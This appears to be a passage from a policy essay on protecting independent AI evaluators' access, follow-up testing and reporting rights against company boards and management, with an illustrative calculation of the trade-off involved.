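The written reply is probably the most useful step for the effort it takes. A director who would put off a finding until the next meeting may be reluctant to sign a statement that the company will leave its monitoring broken. It also helps a cautious director in the minority, because the other directors have to give a reason.

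The test on day 45 is meant to catch honest mistakes. Management may sincerely report that it has repaired its monitoring when it has repaired only the monitor that failed. If the evaluator has left by then, nobody outside the company will know. The contract should therefore pay for the return visit in advance, or at least guarantee access for it.

An evaluator's right to take concerns outside the company needs a limit. The committee might decide that a risk is small and that fixing it would do more harm than good. If the evaluator could take every such disagreement outside, it would start to replace the board. A reasonable rule would let it go outside only when the directors haven't answered, when they have accepted a breach of the law or of a public promise, or when someone has misled them or the evaluator. Other disagreements would stay in the company's records, where a later evaluator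 could find them.

Management could defeat the timetable by ending the contract on day 10. To prevent this, only the committee should be able to dismiss the evaluator early, and it should have to give the named outsider its reasons. Open findings should remain open after a dismissal. An evaluator that takes no payment, such as METR, can still lose its access, so the contract should protect that as well.

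Lawsuits are another way to punish an evaluator. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct.

At Meta and SpaceX, the committee also needs protection, because a clause that lets only the committee dismiss the evaluator does little if the chief executive can first replace the committee. A supermajority rule would help, especially if a regulator or a law imposed it, because whoever controls the votes can often reverse an internal rule.

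### Whether companies would grant less access

The main objection to these rights is that they could give executives another reason to restrict access, especially if a finding could reach an attorney general.

How much this matters depends on how many findings the board would otherwise ignore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator discovers 50% of the serious problems at a company and the board acts on 40% of those. The company then fixes 20% of its serious problems. If the new rights made the board act on 70% of findings, the company would fix more problems than before as long as worse access didn't reduce the share the evaluator discovers to below 29% (20 ÷ 70).

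These rights can help much less when the board is conscientious. If evaluators find 50% of a company's problems and the board already acts on 90% of those findings, the company fixes 45% of its problems. Even if the rights raised the 90% to 100%, the company would fix fewer problems than before if discovery fell below 45%. So the rights are most valuable where the board is weak. Unfortunately, management may also find it easiest to restrict evaluators' access there, because the directors won't object.

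Companies already restrict access even though evaluators lack most of these rights, as OpenAI's pilot shows, so evaluators would not be giving up unrestricted access. The later steps are the ones executives are likely to fear, and a company that answers evaluators' findings on time would rarely face them.

It also helps if refusing access has consequences for the company. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result. If a company wouldn't let the evaluator see the monitoring records, the evaluator would report that it could not establish whether the monitoring worked, and customers and directors could draw their own conclusions. They also propose that a company objecting to a request would have to suggest another way to provide the evidence, and the arbitrator would decide whether it was good enough. They model this on European rules for researchers who want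 data from large online platforms.

These replies don't fully answer the objection while evaluation remains voluntary. A company can decline to sign the contract, and a rival evaluator may accept easier terms to win the work. A law that applied to every large developer would remove that choice, which is a good reason to include these rights in the rules for compulsory audits. Illinois has until 2028 to decide what information its auditors may see and to whom they may report it.
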